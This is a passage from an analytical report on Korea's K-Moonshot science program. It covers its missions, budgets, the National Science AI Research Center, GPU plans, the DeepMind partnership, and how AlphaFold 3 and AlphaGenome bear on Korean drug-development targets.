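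This complicates STEPI's advice. Directors with real budgets could move faster, but any conflict of interest would also do more harm. The case for giving them budgets is strong only if the ministry also vets them carefully and makes them give up competing roles.

The post was still empty at the end of July. NST planned to advertise it for about two weeks and expected a successor to start around September, according to KOSAC's *Government to refill vacant K-Moonshot AI scientist project director post*. Searches found no report that anyone had taken the job.

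### The roadmap and the money

In August the ministry was still consulting experts on the humanoid mission, and the roadmap was due in September (Money Today, *September K-Shoot roadmap to be unveiled... 'K-Humanoid' goal set*, 2026; "K-Shoot" is a machine mistranslation of K-Moonshot). Ministers adopted the roadmap that month, as planned. At the policy seminar on 10 November, 송 reported, the ministry said that K-Moonshot should produce industrial and economic results as well as scientific ones. Bae had called for much the same in March and at the launch in May.

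K-Moonshot has no single pot of money in the February design. The ministry planned to draw on three sources:

- part of the budget for "strategic research projects" at the government-funded institutes;
- projects that other ministries already run or plan, once each ministry and the relevant director agree to link them to a mission;
- new large projects, which the directors would plan as soon as they took office and which could receive priority in the 2027 budget.

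The last of these was difficult because the institutes were due to settle their 2027 requests for strategic research projects in April, and the directors did not start until late May. The directors could still influence the new projects, but much of the planning should have been finished by the time they arrived.

Searches found no separate 2027 budget for K-Moonshot, which may be partly because so much of its money is in other budgets under other names. Without one, outsiders can't compare the program's results with its cost, or tell new spending from existing projects relabeled as K-Moonshot.

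The 4 trillion won reported in the press for 2027 is for the "seven SEED projects", not K-Moonshot. Ministers confirmed the sum on 30 September, according to 송 (2026), in *정부, 7대 SEED 프로젝트 계획 확정…내년 4조 투자*. SEED stands for Strategic Emerging Engines for Disruptive innovation. The government presented it on 12 August as a way to build the industries that Korea will depend on in ten to twenty years. It covers small reactors, fusion, renewable energy, quantum technology, space and aviation, advanced biology, and supply chains for critical minerals and components. Three "mega projects" for established industries such as semiconductors run alongside it, according to 박 (2026), in *정부, SMR·핵융합·양자 등 '7대 SEED' 키운다…미래 먹거리 선점*. A chart from the November seminar lists K-Moonshot next to SEED and the mega projects, which suggests that the ministry sees them as three related programs rather than parts of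 a single plan.

SEED and K-Moonshot overlap heavily, but their dates sometimes differ. K-Moonshot's February strategy called for a fusion plant to demonstrate electricity generation by 2035. Under SEED, the government plans to finish building a reactor by 2035 and generate electricity in the late 2030s, according to 정 (2026), in *10~20년 이후 차세대 먹거리는…SMR·양자·첨단바이오·우주항공·핵융합*. For brain implants, SEED aims to have a product on the market by 2035 that lets people type and operate machines by thought. K-Moonshot's February targets were for implants to help people with paralysis and speech loss by 2030, and to treat blindness and dementia by 2035. SEED's later, more modest dates are probably more realistic, though the September roadmap may have brought K-Moonshot into line with them.

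The overlap could also make it unclear who is responsible. The government intends to set up another task force for SEED, also centered on the deputy prime minister. If the fusion reactor runs late, K-Moonshot's fusion director and SEED's managers could blame each other. At the May launch, Lee Juhan, the president's science and technology secretary, had already warned that K-Moonshot would need several ministries to work together.

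By the autumn SEED seemed to have more of the president's attention. In October the ministry promised detailed plans for each SEED field by the end of the year (Edaily, *SMR·양자·우주 등 7대 SEED 프로젝트 연내 이행전략 마련*, 2026). On 26 November, President Lee named the mega projects and SEED, but not K-Moonshot, as the two main axes of Korea's strategy for future growth. He also complained that SEED was moving too slowly (문, *李 "7대 시드, 속도 더 내야…오늘 한 걸음이 훗날 1000걸음 격차*, 2026). One speech doesn't prove that K-Moonshot has lost support, and much of its work could continue with SEED money. But a director who needs help from other ministries will find it harder to get if they have other priorities.

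### Korean, Japanese and American models

The ministry named three earlier programs as reference points, including Korea's G7 Project of the 1990s, which took longer to prepare than K-Moonshot. President Roh Tae-woo called for the G7 Project in January 1990, a team of seven experts from companies, universities and a public institute began work in May 1991, and the government approved the plan that August. Research groups in 13 fields incorporated what companies and laboratories wanted. K-Moonshot went from its public call to a final list of missions in less than three months. By March, 161 companies had said they were willing to cooperate, but most of the detailed planning remained to be done.

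Japan's Moonshot program, which the strategy dates to 2018, is the closest model for the directors. Its ten goals range from building a fault-tolerant quantum computer to controlling the weather to reduce storm and flood damage. A director assembles a portfolio of projects for each goal, and a project manager runs each project. Japan's top science council decides in the fifth year whether to continue a goal, and the funding agencies review individual projects at set intervals over ten years. Korea's directors can stop a project from reaching its next stage, but the February strategy sets no date for ministers to decide whether to drop a mission. Without such a date, a failing mission could easily continue until 2035, because ending it would require the officials who chose it to admit the failure themselves.

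K-Moonshot has the same productivity goal as the American Genesis Mission but less time to reach it. The American program has ten years, while K-Moonshot has seven from its 2023 baseline and, in practice, about four from the launch of its task force. The American program also has a simpler chain of command, because the energy secretary runs it, controls the national laboratories and must report to the president every year. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced plans to spend $320 million in four core areas. STEPI was most interested in how the American program reviews its scientific challenges every six months, which lets managers find obstacles early. Korea could adopt these reviews without a new law or more money.

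### Which missions DeepMind's work touches

Only two of the twelve missions, drug development and the AI scientist, clearly match the joint research that the ministry and DeepMind announced in April. AlphaFold and AlphaGenome could help with the biology behind new drugs, and AI co-scientist could inform the design of Korea's AI scientist, but neither the ministry nor DeepMind linked any of these tools to a particular target for 2030 or 2035.

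Weather and climate, the remaining field of joint research, does not correspond to any of the twelve missions. The closest item in the strategy is an AI model of the Earth system, one of six scientific foundation models that the ministry wants to develop for general use.

Energy was on Google's list of fields, and K-Moonshot has three energy missions, but neither side announced a project on reactors, fusion or solar cells. DeepMind's partnership with the British government does include clean energy. AlphaEvolve might help with several missions, including semiconductors, if a Korean team had a suitable problem for it. The published research plans did not include robotics, the subject of two missions. As of April, the agreement offered nothing specific for the other ten missions.

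The vacant director's post in the AI scientist mission is therefore a bigger problem for the partnership than a vacancy in the rare earths mission would have been. In May, officials were discussing whether to adopt two DeepMind tools for this kind of research. At the end of July, the mission that stood to gain most from those tools still had no director to decide how they would fit into its work.

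## What does the National Science AI Research Center do?

The science ministry wants the National Science AI Research Center (NAIS) to pool data, computing and AI models for Korean scientists and give them a place to work alongside AI specialists. When Bae signed the memorandum with DeepMind in April, he said research centered on NAIS would start in May, according to The Asia Business Daily. Setting up the center took longer, and its main product, a software platform for research, is not due to be fully in service until 2027.

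### Founding and status

The plan came from the research council NST. Its chairman, Kim Young-sik, told a National Assembly audit on 24 October 2025 that NST would establish AI research centers to help make Korea one of the top three AI powers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Pursuing Structural Reforms Toward 'Top 3 in AI'*. He linked this to the end of the Project-Based System, under which institutes had covered much of their costs by winning separate research contracts. Institutes that compete for contracts have little reason to share data, so ending the system probably made a common center easier to create.

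The opening date moved several times. In January NST planned to open the center in June, according to Digital Today's *msit wraps up agency briefings steps up public communication with live disclosure*. By April the ministry was promising to open it in May. But at the end of June NST still listed establishing the center among its current initiatives (Koo, 2026, *NST vows to accelerate national R&D innovation ecosystem*). A month later 박 reported that the center was still a task group and would formally launch on 1 August, with Yoo Yong-kyun staying on as head. By 18 August it was running a competition under its own name. So at most the task group opened in May, and it already had a director in April.

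English-language reports also call the center the National Science AI Institute, the National AI Science Research Center or the National Artificial Intelligence Research Center.

NAIS appears to be a unit of NST rather than a 24th institute. In its February strategy, the Ministry of Science and ICT asked for extra posts at NST so the center could hire quickly. Reports on the center give no budget, address or number of staff. Staffing matters because NAIS has promised scientists expert help as well as machines. If each of the 23 institutes sent it ten requests a year, and each request took one specialist a month, the center would need about 19 specialists for this work alone.

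### The shared platform

Under the February strategy, the platform will first draw on data from the 23 institutes, the science and technology universities and other research bodies under the ministry. Much of this data is probably of little use to an AI model as it stands. One laboratory may record furnace temperatures in a notebook, and another in a spreadsheet without units. NAIS is to help institutes turn such records into "AI-ready" data, meaning clean, consistent files that describe how the laboratory made each measurement. It will also catalogue Korean and foreign data sets and work with KISTI on a database of scientific papers.

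The ministry plans to begin with data that other scientists can easily check and reproduce, such as calculations, sensor readings and the results of automated experiments. This order is sensible, but it postpones much of the hand-recorded data from older experiments that other countries do not have.

Scientists also need a reason to share data, so the ministry is considering counting shared data as a research achievement and setting up a platform for trading data. It also supports a research data law, which members of the National Assembly would introduce. Until a law requires institutes to hand over data, NAIS will depend largely on their willingness to share it.

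The platform will also provide computing power, mainly from graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train most large AI models. NAIS will host models so that scientists can use them without installing them, and it will test how well the models perform on standard problems. Its specialists will help with small trials, model design, and GPU setup.

This testing role could be useful in the partnership with DeepMind. Hassabis said in Seoul that Google would share its models with leading Korean research institutions, and NAIS could compare those models with Korean ones on the same data. But the ministry also wants NAIS to run and improve Korea's own AI scientist once ETRI and KISTI have built the first version. NAIS would then be judging Google's tools against a system it runs itself, so it would be better if outside scientists set the tests.

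### How a request would work

One aim of K-Moonshot's materials mission is to make strong magnets without heavy rare earths. Suppose a researcher at the Korea Institute of Materials Science wants to make one. She has 600 measurements from earlier magnets and needs a model that predicts a magnet's strength from its ingredients and heat treatment.

She would start with the data. She might use the NAIS catalogue to find another 2,000 measurements at two other institutes, and the center's staff would help put all the measurements into the same units and format. They would also look for missing details. If one institute had not recorded how fast it cooled its samples, the model could wrongly attribute the effect of cooling to an ingredient.

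She would then need computing time. The ministry plans to start with only a dashboard of the institutes' GPUs and a trial of sharing them, so NAIS might find her idle chips at another institute. Later, it wants to bring the chips together in a single computing center that allocates them in real time. Japan already has a single portal where researchers can apply for time on its supercomputers, including Fugaku, according to Herald Business.

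Next, NAIS would help her choose a model. One of the six scientific foundation models in the strategy is for materials and would predict mechanical, magnetic, electrical, chemical, thermal and optical properties together. She could train it further on her magnet data, but with only 2,600 measurements, a much smaller statistical model might do just as well and need hardly any GPU time. A good adviser would test the smaller model first, so the expert help may be more useful to her than the GPUs.

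The model would give her a list of promising recipes, but she would still have to make and test the magnets.

### Self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, AI chooses experiments, robots run them, and the AI uses the results to help choose the next ones. The ministry wants to build such laboratories first for biology and materials and run them around the clock.

Our researcher would first set a goal and some limits, such as the greatest magnetic strength without dysprosium, a heavy rare earth. The program then estimates the likely strength of every recipe the laboratory has not tried, and how uncertain each estimate is. Suppose it predicts a strength of 100 for recipe A, give or take 2, and 95 for recipe B, give or take 10. One common rule adds the uncertainty to the prediction, which gives A a score of 102 and B a score of 105, so the robot makes B. If B turns out to have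 a strength of only 90, the program lowers its estimates for similar recipes and chooses again. Adding the uncertainty prevents the program from testing only small variations on the best recipe so far.

This can save a lot of time. Mixing four additives in steps of 5% gives 1,771 combinations, and testing each at five furnace temperatures raises the total to 8,855 recipes. A robot that made 20 samples a day would need more than 14 months to try them all. If the program found a good recipe within 200 samples, the search would take ten days at most.

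These numbers hold only if the equipment can keep up. Magnets typically need hours in a furnace, so a laboratory with one small furnace would gain little from a robot that works all night. The program improves only the properties that the instruments measure, so it could select a magnet that is strong but rusts quickly.

The ministry wants results from these laboratories to be added automatically to the national platform. This could be one of the most valuable parts of the plan because it would preserve the results of failed experiments. Scientists rarely publish these, and a model needs them to learn what doesn't work. But a company that paid for the experiments might not want its competitors to see the results. The strategy promises guidelines on data standards and quality, but does not explain who could keep such results private.

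### The plan for more than 8,000 GPUs

In February the ministry planned to set aside more than 8,000 GPUs for AI in science, from four sources.

| Source | GPUs planned for science | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth national supercomputer, Hangang | About 2,550 (30% of 8,500) | Second half of 2026 |
| Government purchases of advanced GPUs | At least 3,000 | 2026 |
| University centers for AI in science and technology | About 200 | Second half of 2026 |
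| Dedicated systems for biology and materials | At least 2,500 | 2026 |
| Total | About 8,250 | |

The plan has little margin for a shortfall, and the ministry marked its largest item as subject to change. If science received 10% fewer of the purchased GPUs than planned, the total would fall to 7,950. Universities would get only 200 GPUs, or ten for each of the 20 university centers the ministry planned for 2026. If the 40 centers planned by 2028 had to share the same GPUs, each would have five.

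Scientists may also have to compete with companies for the chips. The strategy offers companies that join K-Moonshot priority use of national GPUs, including those in the supercomputer.

The number of planned GPUs that scientists are using now is unknown, and KISTI's announcement gave no figure for how much of Hangang AI projects in science were using. Hangang began operating in early November with a measured speed of 342.6 petaflops, or 342.6 thousand trillion calculations a second, as 정 reported. It was the world's twelfth-fastest supercomputer in a ranking based on high-precision arithmetic, which matters more for simulations than for training AI. KISTI had hoped for a top-ten place, according to Asia Business Daily's *Combining Supercomputers and Quantum Computing to Become a National Strategic Data Hub*. The same article gives the exact number of GPUs as 8,496, so a 30% share would be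 2,549.

According to the OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), the ministry is spending about 1.46 trillion won on 13,000 GPUs at three Korean cloud companies, Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao. At that price, about 112 million won per GPU, 3,000 of them would cost about 337 billion won. Digital Today reports that NHN Cloud has earmarked 6,120 GPUs for the ministry's national AI projects and has supplied some of them to companies, universities and institutes since 1 April. The company did not say how many went to scientists, and there is no public figure for the dedicated biology and materials systems.

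Researchers can also get computing time without NAIS. Since 20 July, Samsung SDS has provided GPUs to universities and institutes under what appears to be a separate ministry scheme, described in Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS to Supply Blackwell GPUs for National AI Research* (2026). If this and similar schemes grow, NAIS will have to justify itself mainly by its data and advice.

### Working side by side, and the rules this needs

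The strategy includes an open laboratory where scientists and AI specialists can meet daily, because they often need weeks together to discover that they mean different things by a "good" result. The laboratory would have equipment such as robot arms and offer unlimited use of the latest large language models. NAIS would also help the two groups plan joint research.

Korea's institutes were not designed to work this way, so the ministry proposed three special rules. The first would create part-time appointments, so that a chemist could spend half the week at NAIS and keep her post at her own institute. This would require NST to change the rules for all the institutes, and each institute to change its own personnel rules. The second would give NAIS more freedom in hiring and pay, since it has to compete with technology companies for AI engineers. The third would let institutes move their data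 to the center after consultation with the National Intelligence Service, because some of the data could affect national security. It is unknown whether all these rules are in force.

For a magnet researcher, this consultation could take longer than training the model. The delay would depend largely on whether the intelligence service approved whole categories of data in advance or examined every request. The ministry also wants to develop computers for a single person or laboratory, which might avoid some transfers. These computers would run language models with about 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Stored at four bits each, the parameters would take up about 100 gigabytes of memory. A researcher could use such a model on sensitive documents without sending them anywhere, but would still need larger machines to train a model of that size.

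The rules would help Korean scientists more than the visiting DeepMind researchers they work with. A visitor would presumably remain on Google's payroll and wouldn't need flexible Korean pay. A part-time post at NAIS might cause trouble, because the visitor would have duties to two employers, and both could claim the same invention. A Korean scientist could use a part-time appointment to work regularly with Google's staff at the AI Campus without leaving her institute.

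Data access is the harder problem. Permission to move an institute's data to NAIS might not allow a foreign company's employees to see it there, and is even less likely to allow anyone to copy it to Google's servers. The simplest arrangement would be for visitors to work at the center on public data, or to advise Korean colleagues who handle the restricted data.

### What the center has produced

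NAIS's main project is what Yoo calls a "science AI operating system". According to The Asia Business Daily, he presented it at the K-Moonshot launch in May as a platform for raising research productivity. He has not published a detailed design, but the system would presumably divide the country's scientific data, GPUs and models among researchers and their AI agents, much as an ordinary operating system divides a computer's processor, memory and files among its programs.

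In July, Yoo said that NAIS would start running parts of a prototype before the end of 2026 and offer the full service in 2027. Searches found no report that the trial had begun by early December. Even a working prototype would have limited research data to use, because in November the ministry was still promising to standardise the data and open it up.

The center's clearest public activity so far is a competition for AI agents that help with research. NST and NAIS accepted entries from the public until 7 September, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Research Planning to Experimentation and Administration* (2026). They asked for agents that could find research topics, analyse experimental data, draft results or handle administrative work. The ministry had promised such a contest in February. The competition may have brought NAIS some useful ideas cheaply, but an agent that performs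 well in a contest still needs reliable data and long testing before an institute can use it daily.

NAIS will also contribute to the Korean AI scientist, which the government hopes will work as a research colleague by 2028 and at the level of a laboratory director by 2035, according to 이데일리's *2028년 연구동료·2035년 연구소장급···'한국형 AI 과학자' 속도내나* (2026).

No public report names a joint project between NAIS and DeepMind, or a DeepMind researcher who has worked at the center, but Yoo discussed possible projects with the company at the round table in April.

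## What could DeepMind's biology models add to Korean life science?

AlphaFold and AlphaGenome can help Korean scientists decide which experiments are worth doing. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of molecules, including how a possible drug fits into a protein, and AlphaGenome predicts what a mutation changes inside a cell. Both are most useful in the first few years of drug development. K-Moonshot's drug mission aims to make drug development ten times as fast, which will take much more than faster early research because testing drugs in people takes up much of the time.

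### How AlphaFold predicts a structure

AlphaFold 2, the version recognized by the Nobel Prize, mainly predicted the structures of single proteins. Drug developers also need to know how molecules fit together. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that predicts the joint structure of proteins, DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions.

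The user enters the sequence of each protein, DNA or RNA chain and writes any small molecule as a line of text that encodes its atoms and bonds. The software then looks for related sequences in other species. If two positions in a protein tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to suit the other.

AlphaFold 3 next builds a table with a row and a column for every amino acid in the protein and every atom in the drug. A protein of 300 amino acids and a drug of 30 atoms would give 330 rows and 330 columns, or 108,900 cells. Each cell contains 128 numbers describing how two parts relate. The table passes through 48 blocks of the network, which make these relationships more consistent. For example, if part A is close to part B, and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.

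The last stage turns the table into atom positions. It starts with random positions and corrects them step by step until they form a plausible structure. DeepMind trained this stage by adding random errors to the atom positions in known structures and having the model predict the true ones. The model learned how neighbouring atoms bond from small errors and the overall shape from large ones.

The model can predict different structures from different random starts. In most of their tests, Abramson and colleagues used five starts, produced five structures from each, and kept the one with the highest confidence score. The confidence scores estimate the error in each part of the structure and in the distances between parts. A chemist can use them to see, for example, that the prediction is reliable for a protein's core but not for the place where the drug should bind.

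This method can also predict a neat shape for a part of a protein that has no fixed shape. DeepMind greatly reduced the problem by adding predictions from an older AlphaFold model to the training data. That model shows such regions as long, loose loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same.

### How accurate AlphaFold 3 is

The test that matters most for drugs used 428 structures of a protein with a small molecule attached, all released in 2021 or later. Abramson and colleagues trained a separate version of the model on structures from before October 2019, so that its training data included none of the test structures. They counted a prediction as correct if the small molecule lay within 2 ångströms of its measured position, a distance slightly longer than a bond between two carbon atoms.

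AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted how a drug fits into a protein in about 76% of cases, compared with about 52% for Vina, a standard program for this task. Vina had the advantage of starting from the protein's measured structure, while AlphaFold 3 had only the protein's sequence and the drug's formula. A laboratory working on a new target would often have no measured structure to give Vina.

The result is impressive, but the model would probably do less well on an unfamiliar protein, because the researchers did not remove test proteins that resembled ones in the training data. AlphaFold 3 is also less accurate for proteins with few known relatives. It succeeded in only 42% of cases involving chains of sugars attached to proteins. Antibodies, which are important to Korea's biotechnology industry, took far more computing because the researchers picked the best structures from 1,000 random starts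 instead of five.

Even when AlphaFold 3 correctly predicts where a molecule will bind, chemists still have to find out how strongly it binds, whether it will reach the right organ, and whether it is poisonous.

### How AlphaGenome reads DNA

Only about 2% of human DNA codes for proteins. Much of the rest affects when and where cells use their genes, and it contains most of the variants that scientists have linked to human traits. AlphaFold cannot help with these variants because they don't change a protein's sequence.

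*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026) describes AlphaGenome, a model that takes a stretch of up to one million DNA letters and predicts what thousands of laboratory measurements along it would show. These might include how active each gene is in liver cells, or how easily proteins can reach the DNA in a neuron. With earlier models, researchers had to choose between a long stretch of DNA and fine detail. A long stretch matters because the switch that controls a gene can be hundreds of thousands of letters away from it.

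The model works in three stages, set out in *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis*, a study of an inflammatory disease of the spine:

1. An encoder finds short patterns and condenses the sequence into segments of 128 letters, about 8,000 of them for a million letters.
2. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, lets distant segments influence one another.
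3. A decoder expands the result back to single letters where needed, using fine detail saved from the encoder.

For human DNA, the output consists of 5,930 tracks of 11 types. Each track is the predicted result of one kind of experiment in one type of cell or tissue.

To predict a mutation's effect, scientists run the model with the usual DNA letter and then with the new one, and compare the outputs. Avsec and colleagues found that AlphaGenome matched or beat the best outside models in nearly all of 26 tests of these predictions. Splicing, the way cells edit the RNA copies of their genes, is still hard to predict when it differs between tissues, according to a 2026 review, *AlphaGenome*.

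Other laboratories have begun to use AlphaGenome and check its predictions. One group applied it to RHD, the gene behind the Rh-positive blood type, in *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation*. The group scored each variant by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the gene's predicted activity with the variant to its predicted activity without it. The score is zero if predicted activity stays the same and negative if it falls.

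### Following one mutation

Laura Covill, Anne O'Donnell-Luria and their colleagues at the Broad Institute in the United States used DeepMind's predictions to look for causes of rare diseases that earlier research had missed. They found a variant affecting DNM1, a gene strongly linked to a severe form of epilepsy, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026).

When a cell uses a gene, it first copies the gene into RNA. It then cuts out the parts it doesn't need and joins the rest at places called splice sites. A mutation can create a false splice site, so the cell cuts in the wrong place.

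AlphaGenome would take the normal DNA around DNM1 and a copy that differs by one letter, and predict all the tracks for both. According to *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation*, the recommended method compares the two predictions across the whole gene for splicing, but only across 501 letters around the mutation for DNA accessibility.

Suppose the model gives a site a 2% chance of being a splice site in the normal DNA and a 70% chance in the patient's, while most of the other tracks barely change. The difference suggests that the mutation has created a false splice site. Researchers could test this by growing cells with the mutation and reading their RNA.

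In the real case, the model predicted that the variant would cause splicing at the wrong site and make the protein abnormally long. Laboratory screens confirmed the prediction and found nearby variants with similar effects. Google DeepMind chose a success for its announcement, so the case doesn't show how often high-scoring variants turn out to be harmless.

### The AlphaGenome Atlas

The Broad Institute team did not have to run the model on every variant because the Atlas contains predictions for all 9 billion possible single-letter changes in the human genome, three for each of its roughly 3 billion letters. The Atlas was released on 8 September 2026 and takes up a petabyte, more than 30 times the size of the AlphaFold structure database.

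Each variant also has an impact score that combines AlphaGenome with AlphaMissense, DeepMind's older model for mutations that alter proteins. A variant with a higher score is more likely to cause disease, according to NIHR Exeter BRC's *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026). The Atlas breaks the score down by cause, such as splicing or gene activity, which gives researchers hypotheses to test.

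Gareth Hawkes at Exeter tried it on the genomes of more than 54,000 people in UK Biobank, a British health study. By grouping rare variants according to their predicted effects, Hawkes found 22% more links between non-coding DNA and blood protein levels. This result is more useful to Korea than the DNM1 case because it measures what the predictions add across a large dataset.

Korean hospitals could use the Atlas to search for the cause of a patient's rare disease and to study the health of large groups. It covers every single-letter change to DNA, including those found mainly in Koreans, but leaves out mutations that insert or delete DNA. To repeat the British study, Korean researchers would need genomes linked to health records, which DeepMind can't supply. Google DeepMind states that AlphaGenome has not been validated or approved for clinical use, so doctors can't treat the Atlas's scores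 as a diagnosis.

### What Korean users may do with the models

Most Korean university scientists can use these models without the April memorandum, since restrictions on their use apply mainly to companies. By Google's count, more than 85,000 researchers in Korea had used AlphaFold before the partners signed the memorandum.

| Resource | Academic use | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's database of predicted structures | Free | Allowed |
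| AlphaFold 3 website | Free, with a daily limit | Not allowed |
| AlphaFold 3 code and trained model | Free; users must apply for the trained model | Not allowed under the 2024 release terms |
| AlphaGenome | Free to download or use through Google's servers | Through Google Cloud |
| AlphaGenome Atlas | Free | Promised "soon" on Google Cloud in September 2026 |

The AlphaFold database has more than 214 million structures, but the AlphaFold 3 website allowed only 30 predictions a day in 2025, according to *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*. At that rate, a chemist with 10,000 possible drugs would need 334 days to test them against one protein. Large projects therefore have to run the model on their own computers, and the shared computing power promised by the National Science AI Research Center could help.

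Companies can use AlphaGenome through Google Cloud, which makes it more widely available than AlphaFold 3. Google first offered the model in June 2025 as an online service for non-commercial research. By January 2026, when Google released the model itself, more than 3,000 scientists were sending about a million requests a day (SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026)). A Korean university hospital can now run it on its own machines without sending patients' DNA data to Google.

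Korea is also developing a rival to AlphaFold 3. On 28 August, KAIST unveiled K-Fold, which a team led by Kim Wooyeon built for a science ministry project. Kim had attended the round table with DeepMind in April. K-Fold's accuracy was close to AlphaFold 3's in a March evaluation, and it outperformed existing global models on some measures in the team's own tests in August, 정 reported. K-Fold skips the search for related proteins, which makes it up to 25 times as fast as existing models.

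The KAIST team plans to distribute K-Fold free of charge. If the licence allows commercial use, a Korean drug company might gain more from K-Fold than from AlphaFold 3, even if K-Fold were slightly less accurate. Because K-Fold limits what DeepMind's structure models can add in Korea, AlphaGenome may be more valuable there than AlphaFold 3. Korea has announced no comparable DNA model of its own.

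### The AI Bio Innovation Hubs

Neither Google nor the ministry named the operators of the three AI Bio Innovation Hubs when they announced the memorandum in April. A hub in Daegu that started in August appears to be one of the three. The operators of the other two are unknown.

The city of Daegu and Kyungpook National University held the opening ceremony for the hub on 12 August, and it is to receive 54 billion won by 2030, according to *대구시, AI 합성신약 개발 혁신거점 구축…2030년까지 총 540억원 투입* (윤, 2026). The hub works on chemically synthesized drugs rather than biological drugs such as antibodies. The plan is to combine the data and laboratories of universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies.

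The hub will work as a self-driving laboratory for drugs, an approach also called "lab in the loop". Its AI model is meant to propose new molecules and the conditions for testing them, 송 reported from the ceremony. The ministry wants to link the hubs to other autonomous laboratories and a national platform for biological data, according to Herald Business.

AlphaFold 3 could help the Daegu hub choose which molecules to test by predicting which are likely to fit the target. Suppose the hub had 2,000 candidates and equipment that could test 50 a week. Testing them all would take 40 weeks. If AlphaFold 3 reliably picked out the most promising tenth, testing those would take four weeks. The hub could then train its own model on the measurements of how strongly each tested molecule binds.

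But the hub brings universities and companies together. Under AlphaFold 3's terms, a professor could use its predictions in academic research, but a company partner could not use them to develop a product. The hub would need either a special agreement with Google or a different model, such as K-Fold. The working group that the memorandum set up could negotiate such an agreement.

No public report names a life science project that DeepMind has started with a hub, KAIST or Seoul National University since April.

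### What the drug mission now promises

In February, the ministry wanted AI to help create ten new "blockbuster" drugs by 2035, a term that usually means drugs with sales of more than a billion dollars a year. The plan relied on models that can design several types of drug, toxicity predictions good enough to replace animal tests, and automated laboratories. It also assigned work to three public institutes: the bioscience institute would automate experiments and organise data, the chemistry institute would produce biological data, and the toxicology institute would build a digital platform for safety tests.

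The targets became more modest over the summer. In July, the ministry chose two main projects for 2027: an autonomous laboratory for drug research and an AI model of the immune environment around tumours. They are meant to bring three AI-designed drug candidates into clinical trials by 2035 and cut drug discovery time by 90%, according to 송 (2026), in *과기정통부, 내년 AI 신약 개발에 2500억 투입…개발기간 90% 단축*. The projects will receive 32.2 billion won in 2027 and 184.5 billion won over the four years to 2030. The ministry's total 2027 budget for AI drug research is about 250 billion won.

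By August, the mission's aim for 2035 was to have AI-developed drugs in late-stage trials, according to an interview with its director (송, 2026, *남진우 한양대 교수 “AI 신약 병목, K-문샷으로 극복해 개발 속도 10배 향상*). This is a much weaker target than ten blockbusters, because a drug in a late-stage trial has no sales yet. The ministry may still formally keep the original number, but its projects no longer seem designed to reach it.

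The director, Nam Jinwoo, wants to make drug development in general faster and more successful instead of concentrating on a single drug. Nam sees data and automated experiments as the main obstacles. Korea has plenty of scattered data, but few data sets that follow the same samples from molecules to tissues. About half of the drugs in development in Korea are for cancer, which explains the choice of a tumour model. That model is also meant to predict how the body absorbs, distributes, breaks down and excretes a drug, and whether the drug is toxic.

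AlphaFold and AlphaGenome could supply useful inputs to a Korean tumour model, such as the structure of a protein or the effect of a mutation found in a tumour. But they would leave most of the problems above unsolved, because they can't replace the missing Korean data or the robots, and neither predicts what happens to a drug in the body.

### How fast is ten times as fast?

The ministry's "ten times as fast" refers to drug development, which makes it a very different claim from the 90% cut in July. That cut applies only to discovery, the stage in which scientists find and improve a molecule.

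The February strategy does not give the length of each stage, so the table uses round figures typical of the industry. Actual times vary widely between drugs.

| Stage | Typical time (years) | Discovery ten times as fast | Discovery and preclinical tests ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Preclinical tests in cells and animals | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Phase 1 trial, mainly for safety | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
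| Phase 2 trial, for early signs that the drug works | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Phase 3 trial, with many patients | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Official review and launch | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 13.5 | 9.45 | 8.55 |

If discovery alone becomes ten times as fast, the total falls from 13.5 years to 9.45, making development about 1.4 times as fast. The three phases of trials still take 6.5 years, more than two thirds of the new total.

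Speeding up the preclinical tests as well would make development about 1.6 times as fast. Even if discovery and preclinical tests took no time, eight years would remain, and development would be only 1.7 times as fast. To be ten times as fast, the whole process would have to take 1.35 years, less than the Phase 1 trial alone.

AI might shorten the trials too, for instance by finding suitable patients sooner. But doctors still have to give people the drug and wait to see what happens, which can take years when a trial measures whether cancer patients live longer.

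Faster discovery could still decide whether Korea meets its August target. A project that started in January 2027 would normally reach Phase 3 in mid-2036, too late for the mission. With discovery ten times as fast, it would reach Phase 3 in mid-2032. But it would not reach the market until about June 2036, and sales of a billion dollars would take longer. Any Korean blockbusters in 2035 would therefore have to come mostly from drugs already in development in 2026, or from drugs that regulators approve unusually early.

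### Would better candidates fail less often?

This arithmetic covers a single successful drug, but most drugs that enter trials fail. If AI helps companies choose better candidates, they will run fewer trials on drugs that fail, and Korea could get more new drugs for the same money even if each one took almost as long to develop.

By a common rough estimate, one in ten drugs entering trials reaches the market. At that rate, ten successful drugs require about 100 candidates. If AI doubled the success rate, 50 would be enough. That would be a major gain, but getting ten times as many drugs from the same number of trials would require every candidate to succeed.

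The July target of three candidates looks small by this measure. If each candidate has a one in ten chance of reaching the market, the chance that at least one does is 27%, rising to 49% if each has a two in ten chance.

AlphaGenome may do more for the success rate of new drugs than AlphaFold. Many drugs fail because they act on a protein that matters little in the disease. A molecule that fits the protein well doesn't solve that problem, but genetic evidence can help. If people with a mutation that weakens a certain gene rarely get a disease, a drug that blocks the gene's protein is more likely to work, and drugs with this kind of genetic support have done better in trials. AlphaGenome can help identify the gene that a mutation affects.

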